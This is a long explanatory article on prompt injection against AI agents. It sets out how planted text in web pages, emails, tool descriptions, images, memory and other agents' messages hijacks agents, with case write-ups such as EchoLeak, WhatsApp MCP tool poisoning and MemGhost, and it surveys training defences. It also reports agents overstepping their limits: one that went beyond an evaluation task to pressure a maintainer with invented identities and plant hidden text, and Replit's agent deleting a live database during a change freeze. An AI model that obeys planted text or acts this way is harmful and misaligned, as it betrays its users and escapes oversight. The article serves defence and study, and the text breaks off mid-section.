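# Securing AI agents against online attackers: the threats and the defences on offer

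## What an AI agent is and how planted text can hijack it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser, a mailbox, a command line or a payment account. A person gives it a goal, like clearing the morning's mail or booking a flight, and the agent works out the steps and takes them. To do this, it has to read things that strangers wrote. A stranger can plant instructions in a web page, an email or a shared file, and an agent that reads them may carry them out with whatever access its user has given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's or user's. Nobody has found a complete fix, and the available defences differ mainly in where they try to stop the attack.

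### One stream of text

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users before he settled on a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Business people often use the word to mean a software replacement for a member of staff. Willison's definition is the useful one for security because attacks enter through the loop.

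The model in an AI agent only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request to open a page, send a message or run a command. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model as more text. The model reads the result and produces its next output, which may be another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness stops it.

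Everything the model reads is in its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines this as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, and compares it to working memory. Several steps into a task, the window contains the rules set by the operator (the company that built the product), the user's request, the model's earlier output and the results its tools returned.

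Those pieces come from people with very different rights. The operator may set rules, the user may give orders within them, and whoever wrote a random web page should have no say at all. But the model receives everything as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The documentation of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that even a chat with labelled speakers is just a sequence of tokens, in which special marker tokens show who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers attach different levels of authority to these markers. The operator's rules outrank the user's messages, and text from a tool should inform the model without commanding it. The model learns this ranking in training, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

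And the model learns it imperfectly. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models, using identical passages under different markers so that the classifiers could pick up only the marker's effect. When they ran the classifiers on text whose style disagreed with its marker, the results mostly followed the style. An attacker can therefore write a passage on a web page that reads like a user's request, and the model will largely represent it as one, even though the marker correctly labels it as tool output.

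### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older flaw that looks very similar. Many websites keep their records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. A carelessly built site creates each query by joining its own code to whatever the visitor typed, such as a username. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL that ends the username early and adds a command, which the database will run.

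Programmers have a dependable remedy, the parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database treats that text as a value whatever it contains, so if a visitor types a malicious command, the database looks for a user with that text as a name and finds none. Sites that skip this precaution still suffer breaches.

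Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, noticed the likeness in some examples by Riley Goodside, who had made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon a translation task by placing a contrary instruction in the passage it was supposed to translate. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to a customer's text, just as careless websites build SQL queries. Willison proposed the name, and it stuck. (He turned out not to be the first to use it. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had written of "a prompt-injection attack" four months earlier, in May 2022.)

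In the same post, Willison wished for the obvious fix, a model with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered such a model, but injections in the data slot still worked on it. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought a parameterised prompt, which would keep instructions and data separate, was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

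Planted text can hijack an agent because the underlying language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database runs instructions and handles data as different operations, so an engineer can put a barrier between them. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far, which leaves nowhere to put a barrier. Developers can mark the data or train the model to give it less weight, but in his view they are then adding a distinction that the technology itself lacks. Some researchers want to change the technology. *ASIDE* (2025), for example, attempts to build the separation of instructions and data into the model's architecture.

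David C prefers a comparison with a confused deputy, the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, to make successful attacks rarer and less damaging, and to consider whether a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model at all. His claim that prompt injection may never have a full remedy is a judgement about present models, not a proof about all possible ones.

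### Direct and indirect injection

In Goodside's examples the attacker was the person typing. This is direct prompt injection, and it mostly threatens the operator, whose confidential instructions may leak or whose product may write something embarrassing. It overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its maker's safety rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers confuse the two problems and then ignore prompt injection, because they do not much care whether a chatbot embarrasses its vendor.

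Indirect prompt injection should be a greater concern than direct injection. The attacker doesn't interact with the agent directly, but plants an instruction in content that the agent fetches for an innocent user, who becomes the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, the first systematic study of it, which included a taxonomy of the threats and demonstrations against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They observed that people had previously assumed that whoever prompts the model is its user. They argued that once a model retrieves documents, letting it process a stranger's text is much like running a stranger's code.

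The products of early 2023 could do little more than search and answer questions, so part of the study was a forecast. Greshake and colleagues expected attacks on personal assistants that read email, hold personal data and can send messages. They warned that a malicious email could spread from one such assistant to the next like a computer worm. Such assistants are now ordinary products.

### From an email to a data leak

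Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report the company published with the model in September, gives an example. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user later wants a summary of the inbox, so the agent has to read that email along with the others. If it falls for the trick, it sends the month of messages to the attacker, treating the hidden instructions as the user's own.

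1. The email arrives. Nothing happens yet, and the attacker has no further work to do.
2. The user, perhaps days later, asks for a summary of the inbox. The context window now holds the operator's rules and this request.
3. The model produces a tool call to read the inbox. This is just what the user wanted.
4. The harness fetches the emails and adds them to the context window. The user, looking at the same email on a screen, might see nothing odd, but the model receives the hidden text along with the rest.
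5. The model produces its next output. If it treats the planted line as part of the email, it writes a summary. If it treats the line as a request, it produces a tool call to collect the month's messages and forward them.
6. The harness carries out that call. The call is well formed, the agent has permission to send mail, and nothing in the call itself shows that the idea came from a stranger.
7. The messages leave the company. The agent may then go on to write a perfectly good summary.

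The model goes wrong only at step 5, and the harness works correctly throughout. The user makes no mistake either. Ordinary email fraud requires somebody to click a link or believe a lie, but here the user only had to ask for a summary.

The example also meets the three conditions that Willison calls the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could have supplied), and it can send data out. The last condition is easy to meet by accident, since a tool that can load an image from the web, or merely show the user a link to click, can carry stolen information in the web address. A mailbox tool meets all three conditions on its own. Other agents come to meet them as users connect more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging agents into outside software. Each tool may be safe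 by itself, but no vendor can check the combination.

This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing, so the trifecta is a useful test for a user deciding what to connect. But it only tests for data exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. An agent with no access to private data and no way to send anything out can still delete files on a stranger's instruction, and an agent with a payment account can buy the wrong thing. Untrusted content and one dangerous tool are enough to cause those harms.

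### Counting successes

Whether the attack works at step 5 depends partly on chance, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, a term with two easily confused meanings. The attempt-level rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios, such as summarising an inbox or repairing a program, in which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of 10 scenarios and 20 of the 1,000 succeed. The attempt-level rate is 2%. The scenario-level rate is 10% if all 20 successes fell in one scenario, but 100% if each scenario had two.

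The gap matters because attackers can usually try again. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1% (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. To keep the risk over 100 attempts at 1%, a defender would need to reduce p to about 0.01%, or one success in 10,000 attempts.

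Real attempts are not independent. In one coding test, Anthropic made 200 attempts per scenario without its extra injection detectors, and 9.26% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, a scenario would have had about a four in a billion chance of withstanding all 200, yet 9 of the 40 scenarios did. Evidently some situations are much easier to attack than others, in which case putting the average rate into the formula overstates the risk in a typical situation. If an attacker learns from each failure, the formula tends to understate the risk instead.

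A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds, as a determined criminal would. Anthropic warns that static tests can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall to a new one. It also says that its own adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers seldom know the details of their target system, and each failed attempt may expose them.

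How much a low attack success rate protects an agent depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, a comment on tests by Google DeepMind, Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one success. That seems right when the attacker can freely try thousands of times. It is too harsh when tries are few or somebody is watching the logs, because cutting the success rate a hundredfold means the attacker needs about a hundred times as many tries to succeed, and each one is a chance to get caught.

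However, an attacker can make many tries with little effort, because one planted text can reach many agents. Anthropic notes that the attacker in the inbox example need not pick a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes and, the company writes, compromise every agent that summarises it. "Every" assumes that the attack always works, but even at the invented 1% success rate, one email sent to a thousand agents would yield ten victims on average. That average does not depend on whether the agents fail independently, but the spread around it does. If many of the agents run the same model with the same rules, a text that fools one is likely to fool others, so a mailing may produce no victims or a great many at once.

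### Where the defence might go

People who accept all of this still disagree about where to put the defence and which layer to rely on when the others fail. The inbox example shows the four main views. The first is to train the model to treat the planted line as text to summarise and never as an instruction to follow. The second is to add separate filters that look for injected instructions in the incoming email or for a suspicious request to forward mail. The third is to redesign the system so that the part that reads strangers' emails cannot choose what happens next. The fourth is to limit what the agent may do, for example by letting it draft messages but requiring a person's approval to send them. Vendors often combine these approaches. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to resist injection, inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and in some products also checks the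 model's tool calls.

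## The routes by which attackers reach an agent

An attacker must put text or an image where the agent will take it in. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the route of an attack from the harm it causes, because the same harm can arrive by several routes. An attacker might delete a user's files through an email or a poisoned plugin, and the same email might instead lead to a leaked password or an unauthorised payment. The route determines who can attack and what kind of repair is possible, while the damage depends mostly on what the agent can do once hijacked.

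Li and colleagues tested twelve models in three agent frameworks and found that risk varied sharply by entry point. Agents often failed to recognise attacks that came through compromised plugins, stored state or long chains of actions.

Most public cases of attacks on agents are demonstrations by researchers, many of whom work for companies that sell security products. A demonstration proves that an attack can work on a real product, but it is poor evidence of how often criminals use that attack.

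### Web pages and search results

Anyone who can publish a web page, or post a comment on somebody else's, controls part of what a browsing agent reads. If the page turns up in search results, the agent may find it without the user naming it.

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Intezer demonstrated an attack on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a monthly digest from the security vendor Adversa AI, text too small for a person to notice led Kiro to rewrite its own configuration file and start an MCP server that the attacker controlled. The server ran with the programmer's privileges. Amazon has fixed the flaw. An agent should therefore not be able to edit the file that controls which programs it may start. The same digest lists two flaws in Cursor, a rival coding tool, that let poisoned search results overwrite part of the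 software enforcing its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent. Both flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading what the user has open on another. A browser agent that works across websites has to cross that boundary, so text on one site can steer what it does on the others. On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, the security company Zenity demonstrated this on Claude for Chrome, Gemini, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Callahan reports on the news site Forkast that the user only had to visit a compromised page, and that some vendors declined to issue a patch.

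The weakness that Zenity presents as a new class, "Intent Collision", looks more like indirect prompt injection in a program that already holds the user's logins. In a demonstration on Claude for Chrome that Notebookcheck describes, the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. One malicious email then let the attacker use those logins to take the contents of Gmail, gain access to all of Google Drive, and take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

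### Email, calendars and shared documents

Email is the easiest way to target a particular person, since the attacker needs only their address. Calendar invitations work much the same way, and Zenity used one against Comet.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs found in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail, files and chats. The attacker sends an employee an email containing text meant to manipulate Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the search may bring up that email alongside internal documents. The attacker's text then leads Copilot to put sensitive material into the web address of an image in its answer. The image loads automatically, which sends the material to the attacker without anyone clicking on anything.

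*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past the defences Microsoft had put at each stage. A filter for injected instructions missed the email because it was worded as an ordinary request to the person receiving it. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. The web page loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch material from any other site. The email also kept Copilot from citing it as a source, so the employee saw little sign of the attack.

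In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the finders' own account, Ravia (2025) says that the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and any fetched files, and that no customer setting would have prevented it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published in June. Microsoft says that no customers were affected, so EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration.

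Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips some links and images from outside content, and can reportedly restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in certain contexts. That restriction makes Copilot less useful when an outside email contains the answer an employee wants. Ravia argues for a more general rule, that an email from outside the organisation should never be able to direct the model towards data from inside it. This rule addresses the central problem, but it is hard to enforce when the email and the internal data are in the same context window.

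An email attack can also spread. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a demonstration by the security company Radware on ChatGPT's connections to email and other services. The attack could persist in an account and spread like a worm, much as Greshake and colleagues forecast in 2023. OpenAI patched the vulnerability on 16 December 2025.

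### Images and screens

In many agents, the harness takes a screenshot and the model uses it to choose where to click. An attacker who controls a product photograph, an advertisement or a profile picture in that screenshot therefore controls part of the model's input.

The simplest attack puts written words in a picture, and the model reads them as it would any text. An adversarial image need not contain any words. The attacker computes a slight change to an ordinary picture that makes the model interpret it as something the attacker has chosen. The calculation limits how much any pixel can change, so the picture looks the same to a person. A filter that looks for suspicious words would find none. However, the attacker has to fit the change to particular models, and an image that works on one model may fail on another.

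Chen Henry Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested such images on agents working in VisualWebArena, a set of realistic websites built for research. They wrote 200 tasks in which the attacker's goal differed from the user's. The attacker could make imperceptible changes to one image that took up less than 5% of the page's pixels. The agents pursued the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases, and the attacks also broke agents that reviewed their own work or compared several plans before acting. This was a laboratory test on models from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to today's models. But the route is still open. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers from 2026 that found screenshot-reading agents vulnerable to visual injection.

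Defences against misleading images are weak. An agent can compare what it sees with the page's underlying text, which would expose a picture that makes one product look like another, but a dishonest seller can write a description to match the picture. For purchases, it is safer to have ordinary software check the price and recipient before any money moves.

### Tool descriptions and plugins

Anyone who supplies a tool through MCP also supplies a description of it in ordinary language. The harness puts the description in the context window so that the model knows when and how to use the tool. A malicious supplier can therefore get text into the context window even if the model never uses the tool.

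In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* showed that a malicious server can change how an agent uses a trustworthy one. The researchers connected the coding tool Cursor to a trustworthy WhatsApp server and to their own malicious server, which offered a harmless-looking tool for random facts. After the user approved that tool, the malicious server changed its description. The new description made the agent send the user's message history to the attacker's number through WhatsApp, without needing to call the malicious tool. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have prevented the attack, because the server only had to supply a description.

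Cursor did ask the user to approve the outgoing message, but an approval step protects people only if it shows them what they are approving. The approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen messages.

PolicyLayer, a vendor of controls for agents, recommends locking each server to an exact version of its code, showing users the full description at installation and asking for approval again whenever a description changes. These measures would have exposed the switch, but they would not have stopped Invariant Labs' second experiment, which needed no malicious server. The researchers sent the victim a WhatsApp message, the agent read it while listing recent chats, and the victim's contacts leaked. They found this version somewhat harder to pull off, possibly because models are less likely to follow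 instructions in a tool's output than in its description.

Plugins were involved again in July 2026, when four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups these attacks together, and they include forged clicks on Claude for Chrome and the poisoning of an agent's memory. Adversa AI also lists an attack involving ChatGPT's connectors, which link ChatGPT to a user's other services.

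An attacker can also reach an agent by faking a user's click, which requires no planted text. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that can start any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The security company Manifold found that the extension did not check whether a person had made the click, so any other extension with access to that website could fake one. By default the user still has to approve the task, but in the mode called "Act without asking" it runs silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one.

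The Hacker News (2026) inspected the extension and confirmed the finding, which Manifold had reported to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report, and the flaw was still there on 14 July. After the earlier report, Anthropic had made one real improvement by limiting other extensions to the nine fixed tasks instead of letting them supply any text.

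Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, but that label doesn't seem to fit well. The model correctly carries out a legitimate built-in request, and the fault is in the software that accepted an artificial click. The attack works whichever Claude model the user has chosen, so training models to resist planted instructions would not help. Manifold proposes fixing this with one line of code that rejects artificial clicks.

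In Zenity's AgentForger, a similar demonstration from that summer, one click on a malicious link created a new agent inside an employee's ChatGPT workspace. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, the forged agent inherited the email, calendar and storage access that the employee had already granted, and could keep working long afterwards. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

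### Code repositories and packages

Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers. On a public software project, anyone can report a problem or propose a change, and the project's files may come from many contributors. Coding agents can also run commands, which makes a successful injection unusually dangerous.

In December 2025 the security company Aikido showed that a problem report from the public could expose access keys at Google. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts how the researcher Rein Daelman submitted a report containing hidden instructions to the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An automated agent handling such reports ran commands that exposed the project's access keys, including those for Google Cloud. Google patched the flaw within four days. The agent had been reading text from the public while holding the project's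 secrets. If the agent that reads public text holds no secrets, an attacker who hijacks it has none to steal.

Attackers can reach an agent through packages, the ready-made components that programmers install, without using a deceptive instruction. Becca Lynch of NVIDIA built a demonstration in which a proposed change added a malicious package to a project's list of requirements. Cursor, running with automatic approval, installed the package, which gave the attacker access to the machine. A careless human programmer could have made the same mistake. Projects already defend against it by checking new packages before anyone installs them, and the same check works for agents.

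Attackers targeted the coding assistant Amazon Q in 2025. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* puts the assistant's installations at more than 950,000, though this figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long programming and system-administration tasks, with 56 kinds of attack planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. A second language model judged that the planted text had influenced the agent's actions in an average of 19.6% of attack runs. The rate was 15.4% when measured by automatic checks for specific evidence, such as a changed file or a connection to the attacker. Individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. They included some quite old models and none of the latest. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so users would seldom have learnt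 of the attacks their agents resisted.

### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions about their user's preferences, contacts and past tasks. This memory is unusual because it is both a target and a route. An attacker must first use another route, such as an email or a web page, to plant a false note. That note can then mislead the agent in every later session, even if the user has deleted the email.

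*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrated this with an attack called MemGhost. The attacker sends a single email and never sees how the agent responds. To make that email more likely to work, the team trained a language model to write such emails by having it practise on a local imitation of a typical personal agent. They then sent the resulting emails through a real email server to agents they had set up themselves.

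An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of having done so, and later acted on it in a new session. MemGhost succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against the open-source agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Those results assume that users do not watch the agent's tool calls or read its memory files. That assumption seems fair for most people, particularly when the agent checks the inbox on a timer while its user is doing something else. The harness could notify the user whenever the agent stores something and name the email or page it came from, without relying on the model to mention it, though users might soon ignore such notices. Zhang and colleagues found that MemGhost remained effective against the existing defences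 they tried, which included input filters, protections in the model and controls in the surrounding system.

Web pages can plant memories too. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports an August 2026 analysis by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a page as a "fact" and retrieves it weeks later during unrelated work. Attackers can also steal stored memories. Adversa AI lists a demonstration that made Claude leak what it had stored about a user, without using an MCP server or running code.

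### Messages from other agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents that pass requests and results to one another. An attacker who hijacks or impersonates one agent can then send messages to the others. Adversa AI summarises a study in which agents carried out harmful tasks when told that another agent had already approved them. The obvious fix is to keep approvals in a record that the agents cannot write to, and to check that record instead of trusting a claim in a message.

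In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers ran six agents around the clock in a live laboratory, with their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted command lines. They recorded ten security breaches, in which agents leaked real data and sent defamatory messages, and six cases of safe behaviour. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

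In one real attack, an AI agent acted without orders from a human attacker. LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026) describes the case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in August 2026. During a routine evaluation, the agent went beyond its assignment and tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, inventing false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. After working out that an AI assistant was helping to run the project, the agent planted text that the assistant could read but people would not see.

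### Which of these failures are new

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list and names incidents for six of the ten. Most of the risks are recognisable variants of older ones, although OWASP does not divide them into old and new.

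| Risk on OWASP's list | Incident OWASP names | Older relative |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | None close: ordinary text changes what the program is trying to do |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q | The confused deputy |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None | Stolen passwords and excessive access |
| Agentic supply chain | An attack through GitHub's MCP server | Malicious packages, although here a description can be enough |
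| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | Flaws that let outsiders run commands |
| Memory and context poisoning | An attack on Gemini's memory | Corrupted records, although here the record can also give orders |
| Insecure communication between agents | None | Forged messages |
| Cascading failures | None | Faults that spread through connected systems |
| Exploiting people's trust in agents | None | Confidence tricks |
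| Rogue agents | Replit | None close: the agent goes wrong with no attacker |

The older flaws usually have known repairs. A programmer can reject a forged click, verify who sent a message or pin a package to one version, and these repairs work whatever the model does. Goal hijacking has no such repair, and it makes several of the older flaws easier to reach. SmarterArticles counts prompt injection as a factor in six of OWASP's ten risks. In Kiro's case, a sentence on a web page set off a familiar kind of failure, running an outsider's program.

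EchoLeak also combined a flaw in the model with flaws in the software around it. The planted email exploited the model's inability to separate instructions from data, and the stolen material got out through gaps in link removal and in a list of approved websites. Microsoft could close those gaps without solving prompt injection, so an attack that exploits a flaw in the model can sometimes be stopped outside the model.

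Attackers have caused less documented harm than Sotiropoulos and colleagues imply when they call the ten risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". EchoLeak, their example for the first risk, affected no customers. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, but nobody had attacked it.

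## The case for training models to ignore planted instructions

Many of the attacks described so far work only if the model treats a stranger's text as an order. The most direct defence is to train the model not to, and model developers have good reasons to start there.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads. A software project's setup guide is a list of instructions, and a coding agent has to follow them if a programmer asks it to install the project. An invoice contains a request to pay a certain sum into a certain account. An agent needs those details if the user asked it to pay the bill, but should pay nothing if the user only asked for a summary. Whether text is useful or hostile depends on the task, and the agent's model has the user's request, the document and the work so far in its context window. A separate filter could receive the same material, but it would need to be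 about as capable as the model it protects to judge it equally well, and the same tricks might work on it.

The hardest attacks to stop involve actions that look like ordinary work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one, an agent sorting a user's email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and the user misses the deadline. The agent has permission to mark messages as read, and the tool call looks harmless. It is wrong only because the user wanted to hear about urgent messages.

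Training also protects every product built on the model. A small company that builds an email assistant on a hardened model gets the model's resistance without designing its own defence. Yang and colleagues write that researchers usually regard training as the most reliable kind of defence because the resistance is part of the model and does not depend on software wrapped around it.

### Ranking instructions by their source

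In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator above the user and gives text from tools no authority of its own. This training has roughly three steps.

1. They generate many conversations that contain instructions of different ranks. In some, the instructions are compatible, as when the operator sets up a travel assistant and the user asks it to reply in Spanish. In others they conflict, as when a web page tells the travel assistant to send the user's passport number to a stranger.
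2. They work out the right response to each conversation. If the instructions are compatible, the right response follows both. If they conflict, it is whatever the model would have written had it never seen the lower-ranked instruction.
3. They train the model to produce those responses, either by imitating examples or by earning a reward.

The conversations without a conflict are important, because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to refuse anything unusual.

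The ranking helps only if the model correctly recognises where each piece of text came from, and work by Ye and colleagues suggests that an attacker can get planted text ranked higher by imitating a user's style. The ranking also doesn't settle how the model should treat the setup guide. The guide has no authority of its own, but the user has told the agent to follow it, and the model still has to work out how far that permission extends.

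### Learning from examples of attacks

Academic researchers have tried a more targeted kind of training. StruQ (2024) puts the user's request and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers that the surrounding software removes from any outside text. It then takes an already trained model and trains it further (fine-tuning) on examples with a stray instruction planted in the data section. In each example, the correct answer responds only to the user's request.

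SecAlign (2025) added examples of what not to do by training the model on a pair of answers for each planted instruction. One answer responds to the user and the other obeys the attacker, and the training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Meta later released large models trained this way, called Meta-SecAlign.

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn what those attacks look like without learning what makes them wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this by rewriting 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the planted text and the tool it was meant to trigger, but made the harmful request look like a natural part of the job that the agent should carry out several steps later. The original attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in about 3 of the 48 cases, and the rewritten ones in about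 10.

Their own defence, CODEL, replaces the fixed collection with a search program that keeps looking for attacks the current model still falls for. The model trains on those attacks, the search begins again, and so on for several rounds. The reward for each step the model takes is

R = safety + progress − formatting penalty

The safety term is +2 if the model spots and refuses the attack, −0.5 if the result is unclear and −8 if the attack succeeds. The progress term is +1.2 if the step advances the user's task, −0.15 if it achieves nothing and −2.5 if it wastes the step. A model therefore scores 3.2 if it refuses the attack and advances the task, −0.5 if it refuses the attack but wastes the step, and −6.8 if it obeys the attacker while advancing the task. The formatting penalty is at most 0.5.

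Without the progress term, a model could score well by refusing to do anything. CODEL, which includes the term, cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%, and agents completed 83.1% of their users' tasks while under attack, compared with 60.2% for the best rival defence. These results come from academic benchmarks on two base models, but OpenAI has used a similar method on its commercial models.

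### Attackers that learn

Human red-teamers are too slow to supply all the attacks this kind of training needs. Automating the work was difficult because attackers have so many different goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an early OpenAI paper on the problem, points out that no single automatic grader can recognise every kind of successful injection. OpenAI therefore generated the grading rules automatically, as well as the attacks.

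By December 2025 OpenAI was using an automated attacker on ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker as a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results to make it more likely to repeat the behaviour that produced them. The attacker would draft a planted text and send it to a simulator, which predicted how the browser agent would respond and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise the text and try again several times before settling on a final version. It had an advantage over real attackers because OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning.

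The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's published example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that had worked and rolled it out to all Atlas users. It also uses records of such attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, for example in its monitoring, and says it can feed attacks by real criminals into the same process. The process lets OpenAI defend against a whole class of attacks before anyone outside the company finds it, but users depend on OpenAI finding it first.

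### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger version of this idea. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use it.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders, a varied group of language models, earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing the original task. As the defenders get better, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks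 to keep earning rewards. The harms in OpenAI's sample conversations include fraudulent payment instructions, stolen cloud credentials and disabled two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026).

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors had done the same for each model since GPT-5.3. An early version fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time with text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The same technique fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Human attackers in a public competition also found this technique, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified there.

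GPT-Red also works on targets it did not train on. OpenAI built a copy of that competition's test scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It then attacked an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

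OpenAI reports, from tests it chose and ran itself, that training against GPT-Red left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities unaffected and did not make it refuse legitimate requests. If so, users give up very little for the extra resistance, which is a large advantage over defences that restrict the agent.

### What OpenAI's own tests found

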